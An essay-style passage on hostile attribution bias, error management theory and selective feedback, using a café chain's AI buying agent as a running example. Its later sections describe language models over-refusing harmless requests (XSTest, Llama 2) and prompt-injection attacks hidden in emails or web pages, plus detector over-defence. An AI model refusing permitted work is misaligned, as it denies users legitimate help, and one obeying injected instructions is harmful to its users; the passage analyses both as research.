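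They also reanalysed an experiment in which rats chose between three holes for sugar pellets. Some of the rats had received rising doses of methamphetamine, a drug that often causes paranoia in people. Like the paranoid players, these rats left winning options more often, and the model described both groups in much the same way. Unlike the players, the rats also kept returning to losing options. The rats presumably didn't think the holes meant them harm, so this way of learning does not require a belief about anyone's intentions. It may still require a feeling, because the experimenters tested the rats over the four weeks after the drug treatment ended, when the drug could still have affected their mood.

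Only 11 highly paranoid people took part in the laboratory and 16 in the matching online version, and seven drugged rats completed the later tests. Reed and colleagues ran four online versions, but the clearest differences in the model's numbers appeared only in the one that began easy and became harder. When they simulated players with known settings, the model did poorly at recovering how much change the players expected at the start, so that part of the explanation is less secure than the switching itself.

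Later work has repeated the switching result. *Paranoia and belief updating during a crisis* found it both when players chose cards and when they chose possible collaborators who could raise or lower their score. *Assumed shared belief about conspiracy theories in social networks protects paranoid individuals* compared 831 people who chose cards with 707 who chose collaborators, and found that the setting did not affect their beliefs about the task.

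Careless participants could produce the same pattern. *New principles and new paths needed for online research in mental health* warns that people who click at random score high on symptoms that most people lack and also tend to do badly on tasks, which creates a false link between symptoms and poor performance. The warning is about conditions such as anxiety and depression, but it could also apply to paranoia, since most people score low on it. Carelessness probably isn't the whole explanation, because *Different learning aberrations relate to delusion-like beliefs with different contents* linked switching to paranoia but not to several measures of depression, and random clicking should have raised those scores too.

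Researchers disagree about whether the problem is general or specific to dealing with people. Barnby, Mehta and Moutoussis (2022), in *The computational relationship between reinforcement learning, social inference, and paranoia*, gave 693 people a card task and a dictator game. Halfway through, they changed the odds in the card task and the dictator's behaviour in the game. In the card task, more paranoid players switched choices more often and did worse after the change. When the researchers adjusted for age, sex, reasoning ability and understanding of the instructions, the extra switching disappeared over the task as a whole, but some remained after the change. In the dictator game, the more paranoid players saw more intent to harm and revised this judgement less when the dictator's behaviour changed, but their judgements of self-interest were normal.

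Barnby and colleagues argue that a purely general fault in learning should have distorted both judgements. They conclude that paranoia involves a general uncertainty about the world that affects judgements about people unevenly. *Altered Perception of Environmental Volatility During Social Learning in Emerging Psychosis* leaves the question open because its experiment lacked a non-social task for comparison.

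The functional account is compatible with either answer, because expecting people in particular to be malicious is as much a part of inference as expecting the world in general to change. The account would be harder to defend if these expectations depended on feelings. Reed and colleagues found that paranoia predicted how strongly players reacted to apparent changes, while anxiety and depression added nothing. But *Anhedonia and Anxious Arousal Are Associated With Distinct Expectations About the Statistics* used a similar model and linked anxious arousal to expectations about a changeable environment.

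### Moods as settings

The bias could be both a feeling and a way of inferring if feelings are one way the body adjusts its inferences. In *The Evolutionary Origins of Mood and Its Disorders* (2012), the behavioural scientists Daniel Nettle and Melissa Bateson describe a mood as a lasting state in which good or bad experiences change how readily an animal responds to later events. For example, after a bird escapes a hawk, its mood may in effect lower its decision threshold, so that for a while it takes flight at fainter sounds. This is useful if one attack makes another more likely, or if the bird is injured and less able to survive a second one.

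Pete Trimmer and colleagues made a mathematical version of this idea in *On the Evolution and Optimality of Mood States* (2013). They modelled an animal that collects evidence about something that might benefit or kill it, until it has enough to choose whether to approach or withdraw. The animal can make the best decision if it keeps track of how likely each outcome is and how much time it has to decide. Trimmer and colleagues suggest that moods keep track of both.

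A computer program could store the same information as two numbers. For a month after one supplier cheated the café chain, its buying agent could use a lower threshold of evidence for cutting off suppliers, then gradually return to normal. Its judgement would shift without any change in mood. Neither paper is mainly about anger, so applying the argument to hostile attribution is an inference.

Inference could also explain the experiments with insulted students, who may have learned from the first assistant that the assistants in that laboratory were unpleasant. But students who had only written about a recent grievance also became more suspicious, even though a careful reasoner would have ignored the grievance when judging other people.

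Moods may be a crude summary of recent experience that doesn't record whom the experience was with. But the café chain's agent could keep a separate record for each supplier, so that being cheated by one didn't affect how it treated the others. The argument from moods therefore shows that a machine could become more suspicious without feeling anything, but not that its suspicion would spread to others as a person's does.

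Expectations can also reflect experience over a lifetime. In *Lifetime stressor exposure is associated with altered trust formation and social learning*, Nitschke, Mikus and colleagues (2026) studied 168 people who repeatedly decided how much money to entrust to a generous partner and a selfish one. People who had been through more stressful events started out expecting less in return. They entrusted less to the selfish partner, but there was no clear difference with the generous one. Nitschke and colleagues interpret this as trust adjusting to experience rather than being damaged by it. The correlations were fairly small, and a study at one point in time can't show that stress caused the difference.

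### What the models leave out

All these models are compatible with feelings being the cause of the bias. Barnby and colleagues' model describes what players would have to believe to give their ratings, but does not explain why they believe it. Anger might raise a player's estimate of hostility, and anxiety might make other people's actions seem less predictable. Fitting the model to the data cannot reveal an emotional cause, because none of its six numbers represents a feeling.

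The same behaviour can also have different causes. Freeland, Suthaharan and colleagues (2026), in *Excessive Switching in OCD and Paranoia Arises From Different Deficits in Belief-Updating*, reanalysed data from 403 people who had played the card game. Excessive switching occurred with both paranoia and symptoms of obsessive-compulsive disorder. In the model, the switching seen with paranoia came from beliefs about how changeable the game was, while the switching seen with obsessive-compulsive symptoms came from poor learning about which decks were rewarding. Someone watching the players could not have told these causes apart, and there might be others that the model does not include.

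It is also uncertain how much paranoid adults can reveal about aggressive children. Raihani and Bell cite several studies in which paranoid people saw more hostile intent in ambiguous stories, much as aggressive children do. But they describe an experiment by Daniel Freeman and colleagues in which highly paranoid people were more likely than others to see intent in accidental harm and less likely to see it in deliberate harm. Dodge's aggressive children, by contrast, were unusually good at spotting real hostility. The paranoid adults seem to have had more trouble telling the two kinds of harm apart, which a low threshold or a high prior alone would not explain.

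Paranoid people do not always act on their suspicions either. In *Social identification and paranoia*, highly paranoid people were no less trusting or cooperative than others. The games are therefore better evidence of how people come to see hostile intent than of why some retaliate.

### Why an AI system could be a better test

Disputes like this one are much older than the computer models. In *Attribution Bias* (1982), the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Ariel Levi examined whether people misjudge causes because of how they process information or because of what they want to believe. For instance, people often take credit for their successes and blame their failures on circumstances. One explanation is that this protects their self-esteem, and another is that most people expect to succeed, so an outside cause seems a reasonable explanation when they fail. Tetlock and Levi concluded that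 the evidence could not settle the matter, because supporters of each theory could adjust their theory to fit the other side's results.

The same is true of hostile attribution. If people who only watch a dictator game see intent to harm, a defender of the emotional account can say that paranoid people feel threatened even as spectators. If an insult makes students more suspicious, a defender of the functional account can say that anger is just the body's way of changing a threshold. Better experiments on people would help, but an insult will always tend to both anger people and give them new information. Psychologists also can't raise the same child twice, once with trustworthy friends and once without.

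Researchers can copy an AI system and change one thing in each copy. With the café chain's buying agent, they could train one copy on records in which sabotage is common and penalise a second more heavily for trusting a saboteur. If the agent has an internal state that functions as anger does, they could strengthen it in a third copy and suppress it in a fourth. They could then send every copy the same one-line cancellation. On the functional account, the first two copies should become more suspicious even if the researchers also suppress the anger-like state in them. On the emotional account, suppressing that state should remove the bias, leaving at most ordinary mistakes that evidence can correct.

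The clearest test would use a simple program that has nothing resembling anger. If the program still developed the bias, anger could not be necessary for it. Language models are harder to test because records of sabotage also contain a lot of angry writing, so training on them could change both the model's expectations and any anger-like state it has. Even a clear result would only show what is enough to produce the bias in a machine, and Rocky might still have thrown his punch because he was afraid.

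## Whether lopsided error costs need evolution

One of those copies would be penalized more for trusting a saboteur than for cutting off an honest supplier. Psychologists usually trace the human "better safe than sorry" leaning to natural selection, which AI systems never went through. If the leaning depends on selection, the penalty may not reproduce it. But if unequal penalties are enough, developers could give a machine something very similar with a few lines of training code.

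### Snakes, sticks and suitors

Haselton and Buss (2000) named the evolutionary explanation in *Error Management Theory*. They propose that when one kind of mistake repeatedly harmed our ancestors more than the opposite mistake, selection biased human judgement towards the less harmful one. Their examples come from courtship. A man who wrongly thought a woman was interested lost a little time, while a man who failed to notice her interest lost a chance to have children. They therefore predict that men overestimate women's sexual interest. They also predict that women underestimate men's commitment, because a woman whose partner left risked raising a child alone.

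*The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) extends the idea to many other biases. For instance, people expect approaching sounds to arrive sooner than they actually do, so they are ready too early rather than too late. The standard example is someone who sees a long, thin shape in the grass. If she jumps away from a stick, she wastes some energy, but if she stands still beside a snake, she may die.

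The same reasoning applies to hostile intent. *The evolution of error*, a 2013 article by Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, lists 17 works that use it, few of which cite each other. In one, from 1998, Philip Tetlock argues that a state that overestimates its rivals' aggression and arms itself makes a less harmful mistake than one that assumes they are harmless and gets attacked. That depends on the false alarm doing little harm, which may not be the case if the rivals see the new weapons and arm themselves too.

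Johnson and colleagues also separate an engineering principle from a historical claim. The principle is that any system facing uncertainty does better if it leans towards the less harmful error. A smoke alarm that goes off over burnt toast is an example. The historical claim is that natural selection built such leanings into human minds. Johnson and colleagues apply the principle to animals, people, organisations and machines, so supporters of error management theory can accept that a machine could be biased in this way.

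### Working out the threshold

Suppose the café chain's buying agent puts the probability of sabotage at *p*. It can cut the supplier off or keep trusting it. Compared with making the right choice, cutting off a harmless supplier (a false alarm) costs *F*, and trusting a hostile one (a miss) costs *M*.

If the agent cuts the supplier off, its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*F*. If it trusts the supplier, its expected loss is *pM*. It does better to cut the supplier off when

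*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*

which rearranges to

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

When the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 50%. But suppose replacing an honest supplier costs the chain 5, because it has to buy more expensive coffee for a while, and trusting a saboteur costs 100, because cafés have to close. The threshold is then 5/105, or about 4.8%.

If the agent has a calibrated belief that 10% of cancellations like this one are sabotage, it should cut the supplier off. Out of 100 such cancellations, about 90 are accidents. An agent that cuts off all 100 suppliers loses 5 on each of the 90 honest ones, or 450 in total. An agent that trusts them all loses 100 on each of the 10 saboteurs, or 1,000 in total. The suspicious agent would probably seem paranoid to the 90 honest suppliers, but it loses less than half as much as the trusting one.

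McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, show how quickly the threshold falls. If a miss is *z* times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold for an agent that minimizes expected harm is 1/(1 + *z*). It drops from 50% when the two errors are equally harmful to 33% when a miss is twice as harmful, and to 17% when it is five times as harmful. It then falls more slowly, to 9% at ten times and 4.8% at twenty. A fairly modest imbalance therefore produces much of the suspicion.

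Haselton and Nettle state the rule in terms of evidence. The woman in the grass should jump when

chance of seeing this if it is a snake ÷ chance of seeing this if it is a stick > (*P*(stick)/*P*(snake)) × (*F*/*M*)

If there are nine sticks for every snake and a bite is 50 times as bad as a wasted jump, the right-hand side is 0.18. She should jump even if a stick is five times as likely as a snake to produce what she sees. She should therefore jump if there is even a 2% chance that she is looking at a snake.

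The formula can just as easily make an agent trusting. If the café chain depends on a single supplier and has plenty of coffee in reserve, *F* might be 100 and *M* only 5. The threshold is then 95%, so the agent should put up with the supplier even if it is very probably cheating.

The calculation also allows only two responses. Suppose the agent could instead check each cancellation at a cost of 1, perhaps by asking for a photograph of the broken van. If the check always revealed the truth in time, 100 cancellations would cost the agent 100 instead of 450. Real checks are less reliable, but an agent that can check cheaply has much less reason to act on a 10% suspicion.

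### Acting suspicious without being suspicious

McKay and Efferson accept the arithmetic but object to what error management theorists conclude from it. The buying agent correctly believed that the chance of sabotage was 10%. Working out the unequal costs changed what it did, but it still believed the chance was 10%.

They illustrate this with a man who knows that 2% of the women he meets would welcome an approach. He minds missing a chance so much more than getting slapped that he would approach a woman even if the chance of a welcome were only 1%. He therefore approaches every woman he meets and gets slapped 98% of the time. He judges his chances accurately, though to an onlooker he would seem to overestimate them.

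Expected utility theory, the standard account of choosing by weighting outcomes by their probabilities, already predicts all of this without reference to evolution. McKay and Efferson trace the confusion to Haselton and Nettle's definition of adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". Under that definition, a homeowner who buys fire insurance believes her house will burn down.

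The objection matters here because hostile attribution is a way of explaining an act. A boy who thinks the other child probably knocked the puzzle over by accident, but hits back to be on the safe side, has a low threshold for retaliating and no hostile attribution bias. The threshold formula doesn't explain why Dodge's aggressive boys more often said that the other child had meant it, or why Raihani and Bell's paranoid players rated dictators higher on intent to harm.

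McKay and Efferson add that a distorted belief is normally a handicap. When a sound is approaching, it is best to estimate correctly when its source will arrive and move out of the way early. Someone who expects it sooner than it will arrive also gets out of the way, but only because they are wrong. Selection would favour the distortion only if something hindered accurate beliefs. For example, the brain tissue needed to work out the right answer might have used too much energy. Haselton and Nettle leave out this assumption, and without it their argument doesn't show that selection would favour distorted beliefs.

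An observer also cannot infer a suspicious belief from suspicious behaviour. Someone who cuts off a supplier may think sabotage is likely, may think it unlikely but dread its consequences, or may be unusually sure that she is in a business where trusting the wrong firm is ruinous. McKay and Efferson show mathematically that any of these can produce the same behaviour, and that one can offset another that has the opposite effect.

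Johnson and colleagues give some of the missing reasons why selection might distort belief. People often can't keep track of the true probabilities and costs, and the calculation itself is prone to error. A built-in bias might have been quicker or used fewer biological resources. It might also have been easier to evolve in small steps from the brains our ancestors already had. These reasons plausibly explain how biased beliefs could have evolved, but they are not evidence that such beliefs did evolve.

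The evidence for biased beliefs is better in courtship than in most other areas. McKay and Efferson cite a 1982 experiment in which hidden male and female observers watched the same conversation between a man and a woman. Male observers saw more sexual interest in the woman than female observers did. Even here, they note, male and female observers might have started with different expectations, justified by their own experience.

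### When training changes the estimate

Natural selection may have needed special circumstances to distort beliefs, but developers can distort a neural network's beliefs by changing one number in its training. A network that estimates probabilities commonly learns by minimising cross-entropy loss, a penalty that grows as the network assigns a lower probability to what happened. Minimising this penalty pushes the network towards calibrated estimates. A developer who worries about missing sabotage may multiply the penalty by *w* whenever the supplier turns out to be hostile.

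Suppose that a proportion *p* of cancellations that look alike are hostile, and that the agent gives all of them the probability *q*. Its average loss is

−*wp* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when *wp*/*q* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). Solving for *q* gives

*q* = *wp*/(*wp* + 1 − *p*)

With *w* = 1, the agent reports the true probability of sabotage. With *w* = 20 and a true probability of 10%, it reports 2/2.9, or 69%, so it rates sabotage as more likely than not. It would have learned to report the same 69% from records that listed every act of sabotage twenty times, so a lopsided penalty and unrepresentative data can have the same effect.

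This is a biased belief by McKay and Efferson's strict standard, because it departs systematically from what the evidence supports. Unequal error costs alone produce it, without natural selection or anger.

It is fair to call 69% a score rather than a belief, as long as everyone who uses the number knows how the developer produced it. With *w* = 20, the score passes 50% exactly when the true probability passes 1/21, or 4.8%. An agent that cuts suppliers off at a score of 50% therefore treats them exactly as the calibrated agent in the delivery example did, so an observer could not tell the two agents apart.

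A problem arises when another part of the system treats the score as a probability. Suppose a second team builds the part that makes decisions, and they know that a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. They sensibly set the threshold at 4.8%. The system then adjusts for the greater harm of a miss twice, once in the estimate and once in the threshold.

| Estimate | Threshold applied to it | True probability at which the agent acts |
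|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Weighted, *w* = 20 | 50% | 4.8% |
| Weighted, *w* = 20 | 4.8% | 0.25% |

The agent in the last row behaves as if a miss cost 400 times as much as a false alarm. If one of 100 cancellations is sabotage, cutting off every supplier costs 99 × 5 = 495, while trusting them all costs 100. Each team's choice was reasonable, but together they built an agent that loses nearly five times as much as one that trusts every supplier.

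The repair is simple if the second team knows *w*. They can recover the true probability with

*p* = *q*/(*q* + *w*(1 − *q*))

which turns 69% back into 10%. But a café chain that buys its agent ready-made may have no idea that anyone weighted the loss. The formula also works only if the network learned the weighted estimate accurately. For a language model there may be no single *w* to look up, because its developers shape it with many kinds of feedback, each of which may punish trust and suspicion differently.

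An inflated estimate can also lead to bad decisions where the original costs don't apply. Suppose the chain's lawyers ask the agent how likely it is that the supplier committed sabotage. Suing an innocent supplier would cost 100 and letting a guilty one go would cost 50, so they should sue only if the probability is above 67%. The true probability is 10%, but the agent's estimate is 69%, so relying on it would lead them to sue when they shouldn't. A calibrated estimate can serve both the buyer and the lawyers, since each can apply their own threshold.

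Some agents learn from rewards without producing any estimate. If such an agent loses 5 for each false alarm and 100 for each miss, it may learn only when to cut suppliers off. Its training would then bias its actions, as in McKay and Efferson's account, but would not determine what it would say about a supplier's motives if asked.

### What selection might still add

Training that penalizes some errors more than others may do everything that natural selection does here. Error management theorists could cite the limits on human brains as a difference, though machines have limits too. A network too small to estimate every probability accurately has to make some errors, and a weighted loss pushes them towards the kind that is penalized less. This is close to the situation that McKay and Efferson say the evolutionary theory needs.

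They could also point to the age of human biases. Johnson and colleagues warn that a bias suited to our ancestors' lives can do harm when the costs have changed. A trained agent can become outdated in the same way. If the café chain trains its agent during a price war in which sabotage is common and keeps using it after the war ends, the agent will go on suspecting suppliers. But the chain can retrain it within days, while people can't retrain themselves for a new environment so easily.

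In *Error Management Theory and the Ability to Bias Belief and Doubt*, Fox (2024) proposes that selection gave people some ability to adjust their own bias in light of experience and what others tell them. This ability applies to things they can't perceive directly, such as whether a man is being honest. Fox supports the proposal with a theoretical model and examples from published research, so it remains a hypothesis. If he is right, evolution made the bias adjustable, and its level depends on each person's life and culture. Moods may adjust thresholds in a similar way. A developer could give an AI agent an adjustable bias without reproducing the evolution that gave people theirs.

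In humans, natural selection does seem to have set how much each kind of error counts. It favoured traits that left more descendants, so harm to a wrongly accused stranger counted only if it also hurt the accuser. A developer can count that harm in full. But developers might choose badly, for example by penalising only the errors they hear about. Honest suppliers complain when an agent drops them, while successful saboteurs keep quiet, so a company that learns from complaints could end up with an agent that trusts too much.

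### Looking for the evolved bias in people

To show that selection produced such a bias in humans, researchers need to find a bias that the present costs of errors don't explain. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) compared the two explanations in a model and an experiment. When one mistake cost more than the other, people made the less costly one more often. A prompt intended to set off hyperactive agency detection had no detectable effect on their choices.

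Their model gives some reason for caution about that null result. In it, people receive signals about the state of the world, such as a glimpse of something long and dark, and a biased person unknowingly misreads some of them as signs of danger. Unless this misreading is severe, people's beliefs often still move in the right direction, so a real but mild bias could be hard to detect from their choices.

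Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019), in *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device*, tested whether threat makes people detect agents who aren't there. Across six experiments with 233 people, they used frightening pictures, horror-film music and a virtual dark basement. In most of the experiments, participants had to spot a walking human figure among moving dots or hear a voice in white noise. None of the threats increased false detections. In all these tasks, people leaned towards saying nobody was there, the opposite of what a hypersensitive detector would produce.

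The exception was an experiment in which 37 people watched moving shapes and judged whether the movement was intentional. They saw intention in 55% of the clips where the shapes moved at random, compared with 10% where they moved mechanically. Horror music didn't make them see intention more often. But when the shapes moved with a purpose, participants rated that purpose as somewhat more negative with horror music playing (7.0 compared with 6.6 on a nine-point scale). This is closer to hostile attribution than anything else Maij and colleagues measured, since the threat seems to have made people judge an intention they had already seen more negatively. The music made no reliable difference to these ratings for the random clips, where people supplied the intention themselves.

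The music was only mildly frightening. It was also unrelated to the shapes, so participants had little reason to connect their unease with them. The virtual basement caused more anxiety, but it too was unrelated to the voices people were listening for.

Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024), in *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection*, fixed this problem by making the agents themselves the threat. They sent 199 people into a dark, foggy forest in virtual reality for five minutes and asked them to press a button whenever they noticed one of the beings said to live there. The forest was empty. They told one group that the beings were hostile and the other that they were neutral. They led both groups to expect the same number of beings, so the groups had roughly the same prior for meeting one, but the group told that the beings were hostile had more reason to worry about missing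 one.

The group expecting hostile beings pressed the button 4.89 times on average, and the other group 3.08 times. Error management theory predicts a difference in this direction, but it fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.060). A further test could not show that the effect was negligible either. People who reported more anxiety also pressed the button more often, but they reported it afterwards, so thinking that something was following them through the forest may have made them anxious.

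The design is a good test of the evolutionary claim because none of the beings could actually hurt anyone. Someone who considered only the consequences in the experiment had no more reason to press the button for a hostile being than for a neutral one. If a larger study confirms the difference, it would suggest that the word "hostile" triggers caution that the situation doesn't justify. But participants may also have been playing along with the story.

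Expectations have a clearer effect. Szymanek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in a similarly empty virtual world, where people who expected more agents falsely detected more of them. Other researchers have reported that threat also raises detection, but in their experiments, as in those of Maij and colleagues, the threat was separate from the task. So far, there is better evidence that people respond to priors and present costs than that they also have an evolved bias. These experiments are also all about noticing agents, but a café manager with a cancelled delivery already knows there is a supplier.

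### Refusing harmless requests

Safety-trained language models sometimes refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, a fault known as over-refusal. Developers may accept many of these false alarms to avoid one miss, because an unnecessary refusal annoys one user, while helping the wrong person could lead to serious harm. Anthropic applies the same logic in its guidelines for Claude, which is meant to give businesses less benefit of the doubt as the possible harm grows.

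Crude pattern matching would also produce refusals, though of different requests. Suppose someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Nearly everyone who asks wants to avoid an accident, but a few might not, so a very cautious model could have a reason to refuse. It would have no such reason if a programmer asked how to kill (stop) a Python process. Even if a miss were a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, refusing would make sense only when the probability of harm was above about 0.1%. A model that understood the question would put the risk far below that, so a model that refuses has probably reacted to the word "kill".

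In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues released XSTest, a benchmark built around questions of this second kind, with unsafe ones for comparison. Llama 2, an early open model from Meta, refused many of the harmless questions, and the researchers suggested that it was oversensitive to particular words. It refused fewer of them when the researchers removed its standard safety instructions. The questions still contained the alarming words, so the instructions had apparently made the model more likely to refuse because of them. Llama 2 is several generations old, so its results are more useful for seeing how over-refusal arises than for judging how common it is today.

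Pattern matching therefore better explains which harmless requests such a model refuses, and the cost asymmetry explains why it errs towards refusing. A crude filter that penalised both errors equally would refuse many harmless requests and accept many harmful ones. If a developer then penalises accepting harmful requests more heavily, without making the filter better at interpreting meaning, the result will mostly be more refusals of harmless questions that contain alarming words.

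An overall refusal rate can't separate the two causes, because either could raise it. Researchers would do better to vary the wording and the possible harm independently. A model that weighs the harm from each kind of error should answer an alarmingly worded question about computer programs more readily than a politely worded one about poisons, while a model that matches words should do the reverse.

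Refusals are also weak evidence of hostile attribution, because a model can refuse without suspecting the user. It might withhold instructions for growing a dangerous virus from a student it believes is honest, because the instructions could reach someone else or the student could have an accident.

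## Whether skewed experience can teach an agent to expect hostility

An agent whose developers penalise both kinds of error equally can still become too suspicious if it learns from unrepresentative experience. Its developers might train it on records that contain too many attacks, or too few harmless acts that look like attacks. The agent can also skew its own experience by avoiding everyone it distrusts, because it then never finds out which of them would have treated it well. This problem, called selective feedback, also affects people.

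### The hot stove effect

People and organisations often seem to avoid risk and resist change. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) argued that this can come from learning, because learners repeat what has worked and drop what hasn't. Researchers usually attribute it to character or culture. Denrell and March called the pattern the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either.

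In *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005), Denrell applied the idea to first impressions. People tend to see more of those they like. If someone meets a pleasant colleague on a bad day, he may avoid her and never discover his mistake. If he meets an unpleasant colleague on a good day, he will seek her out and soon find out what she is like. Bad impressions therefore last longer than good ones. They are more likely to change when people have to keep meeting, which could explain why people think worse of outsiders than of their neighbours.

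*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the bias appears even if a learner never avoids anything completely. Suppose a learner tries something twice, and the payoffs vary around a true average of zero. If the first two payoffs average above zero, the learner tries it ten more times. Otherwise, it tries only once more. It then takes the plain average of all the payoffs.

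If the first two payoffs average +1, the ten later ones bring the overall average down to about 0.17. If the first two average −1, the single later payoff brings it up only to about −0.67. Good and bad starts are equally common, but bad ones have a larger effect on the final average. When payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, the mean final average across learners is −0.141, and about 59% of learners end up below zero.

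A learner that uses Bayes' rule does better because it gives less weight to small samples. Denrell proves that such learners' beliefs are correct on average, but most of the learners still end up too pessimistic. In one of his simulations, the learners knew that half of the options were worse than zero, yet 57.7% concluded that theirs was one of them. The pessimists had seen less evidence, so their estimates were only mildly negative, and a smaller number of more confident optimists balanced them out. Using Bayes' rule therefore reduces the hot stove effect but doesn't remove it, while more experience does remove it if the learner keeps collecting it.

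### Strangers on video

*Why So Cynical?*, a 2010 paper by Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning, tested whether selective feedback makes people cynical. *The Trust Gap*, a summary by the psychologist Jeremy Dean, describes the experiment. The 120 participants watched short videos of 56 strangers. For each stranger, they chose whether to keep €7.50 or hand it over. If they handed it over, it grew to €30, and the stranger either shared it equally or kept it all. Participants expected 52% of the strangers to share, but 80% did.

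Someone who hands over €7.50 gets €15 back if the stranger shares, so trusting pays on average if more than half of strangers share. Trusting looked barely worthwhile at the expected sharing rate of 52%, but it would actually have returned €12 on average.

Fetchenhauer and Dunning divided the participants into three groups. One never learned what the strangers had done, one learned only after handing over money, and one always learned. After the videos, the group that always learned raised its estimate to 71%, while the other two did not correct their pessimism. In a later chapter, *Trust as a personal resource*, Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues write that the bias "vanished" with full feedback, but 71% is still short of 80%. In the original abstract, Fetchenhauer and Dunning claim only that full feedback reduced it.

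The participants were already cynical before the first video, so the experiment shows that selective feedback can preserve a bias, but not that it created this one. Fetchenhauer and Dunning think that everyday life gives people the same lopsided feedback, which is plausible. A follow-up by Fetchenhauer and colleagues, described in Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are*, also mentions another possible explanation, error management theory. Both could be true, since natural selection might have made people wary and selective feedback might keep them that way. PsyPost's *New psychology research shows people consistently overestimate how much others lie* reports a third suggestion, that people feel tempted to lie for money and assume that others give in.

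Pain isn't necessary for this bias, since Denrell's learner only counts and averages and still has it. People may still often avoid strangers because they remember the pain of betrayal, as the emotional account holds.

In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) looked at when false beliefs survive. They showed people 16 draws from two bags of coloured balls. The bags had the same contents, but three times as many draws came from one as from the other, which led people to think the contents differed. Participants then made 84 draws of their own. In one experiment, with 300 people, some balls won points. In the other, with 301, some balls deducted points from money that participants believed they had earned.

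Where losses were rare, people still thought at the end that the bags differed, by an average of 7 percentage points, compared with about 9 at the start. Where losses were frequent, the belief disappeared. It also faded when people were playing for gains, falling to a statistically insignificant 4 points where wins were frequent. Vanlooy and colleagues conclude that false beliefs are more persistent when people are trying to avoid harm, but 7 points and 4 points are too close for the two experiments to establish this. The difference between rare and frequent losses is more secure. It suggests that mistakes can be hard to correct in a mostly honest market, because a buyer whose current suppliers nearly always deliver has little reason to retry one it wrongly dropped.

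People also have some protection against the trap, because they often trust strangers they expect to cheat them. *Trust versus Rationality*, by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, describes an experiment in which participants put the chance that a partner would share at 45% on average. Based on the odds they required before betting on a lottery, only 30% of them should have handed over their money, but 64% did. Dunning and colleagues attribute this to a social norm against insulting a stranger by questioning his character. People who follow this norm gain experience with strangers they would otherwise not have trusted. An agent that acted strictly on its estimates would miss that experience.

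### One bad delivery

Suppose the café chain's buying agent tries a new supplier who delivers properly 80% of the time, with each delivery independent of the others. The agent knows nothing about the supplier, so it starts with a uniform prior, which treats every level of reliability from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *s* successful deliveries and *f* failures, its estimate of the supplier's reliability is

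(*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2)

This is below one half whenever *f* is greater than *s*. Suppose the agent breaks off as soon as that happens.

Let *r* be the chance that failures ever outnumber successes. There is a 20% chance that the first delivery fails and the agent leaves at once. There is an 80% chance that it succeeds, and failures then have to gain two places instead of one. The chance of gaining each place is *r*, so

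*r* = 0.2 + 0.8*r*²

The solutions are 1 and 0.25. The correct one is 0.25, because successes outnumber failures by a growing margin over time, so some agents never break off. The same method gives (1 − *p*)/*p* for any supplier with a reliability *p* above one half. Here *p* is 0.8, so the result is 0.2/0.8, or 25%.

The agent therefore has a one in four chance of dropping a supplier it should have kept. Four-fifths of these mistakes happen after the first delivery, when a single failure lowers the estimate to one third. The estimate stays there because the agent places no more orders. If the chain tried 100 such suppliers, the agent would drop about 25 and eventually rate the other 75 correctly. Its average estimate would be about 69%, although every supplier is 80% reliable.

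By contrast, an agent that trusts too much can correct itself. If the supplier delivers properly only 20% of the time, the same agent is certain to break off, after 1.7 deliveries on average. If a glowing reference makes it start as if it had already seen ten successful deliveries and no failures, it will still break off, after about 18 deliveries on average. The late coffee may cost the chain a lot of money, but each late delivery also gives the agent evidence that it was wrong, which excessive distrust does not.

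The agent reasons correctly from its prior. If suppliers' reliability really were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, those that failed on their first delivery would succeed on a third of their later deliveries on average, and the agent's estimate would be calibrated. But suppliers in this market are more reliable than the prior implies, and the agent stops learning about the ones whose later deliveries would have shown this. It could correct its prior by pooling what it learns from all suppliers, since the 75 it kept perform so well. But pooling too early would make things worse. If the agent applied one estimate to every supplier and its very first delivery failed, it might stop buying from new suppliers.

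Distrust fades more easily when people keep seeing outcomes regardless of their earlier decisions. In *How Adolescents and Adults Learn About Changes in the Trustworthiness of Others*, people invested more in an untrustworthy partner once he began to return more money. *Ethnic discrimination unlearned* found that repeated dealings made people less biased in whom they trusted. In *A Negative Reputation Reduces Trust Despite Trustworthy Behavior*, a bad reputation had only a small effect on overall trust, because people soon adjusted to what their partners did. The buying agent could copy these conditions by occasionally sending dropped suppliers a small trial order, or by asking other buyers for their records.

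Expecting bad treatment can also bring it about. Fetchenhauer and colleagues cite a four-year study of nearly 20,000 Americans in which cynical people met with more disrespect, which made them more cynical. If the agent drops a supplier after one late delivery, the supplier may be less helpful when the agent needs him again, and the agent would then have real evidence for a suspicion that began as a mistake.

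### Words that attackers use

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, hoping that an AI agent will read and obey them. Developers defend against this with detectors trained on examples of malicious and harmless text. These detectors often flag harmless text that contains words typical of attacks, a fault researchers call over-defence.

Skewed data can produce this fault even in a detector that learns correctly. Suppose the word "ignore" appears in 40% of the attacks in the training data and 1% of the harmless texts. If the data contain equal numbers of each, the detector should treat a message with the word as 98% likely to be an attack. Now suppose a software company installs the detector. Only one in 1,000 of its messages is an attack, and 20% of the harmless ones contain the word, perhaps because programmers discuss which warnings to ignore.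 The true probability that a message with the word is an attack is then about 0.2%.

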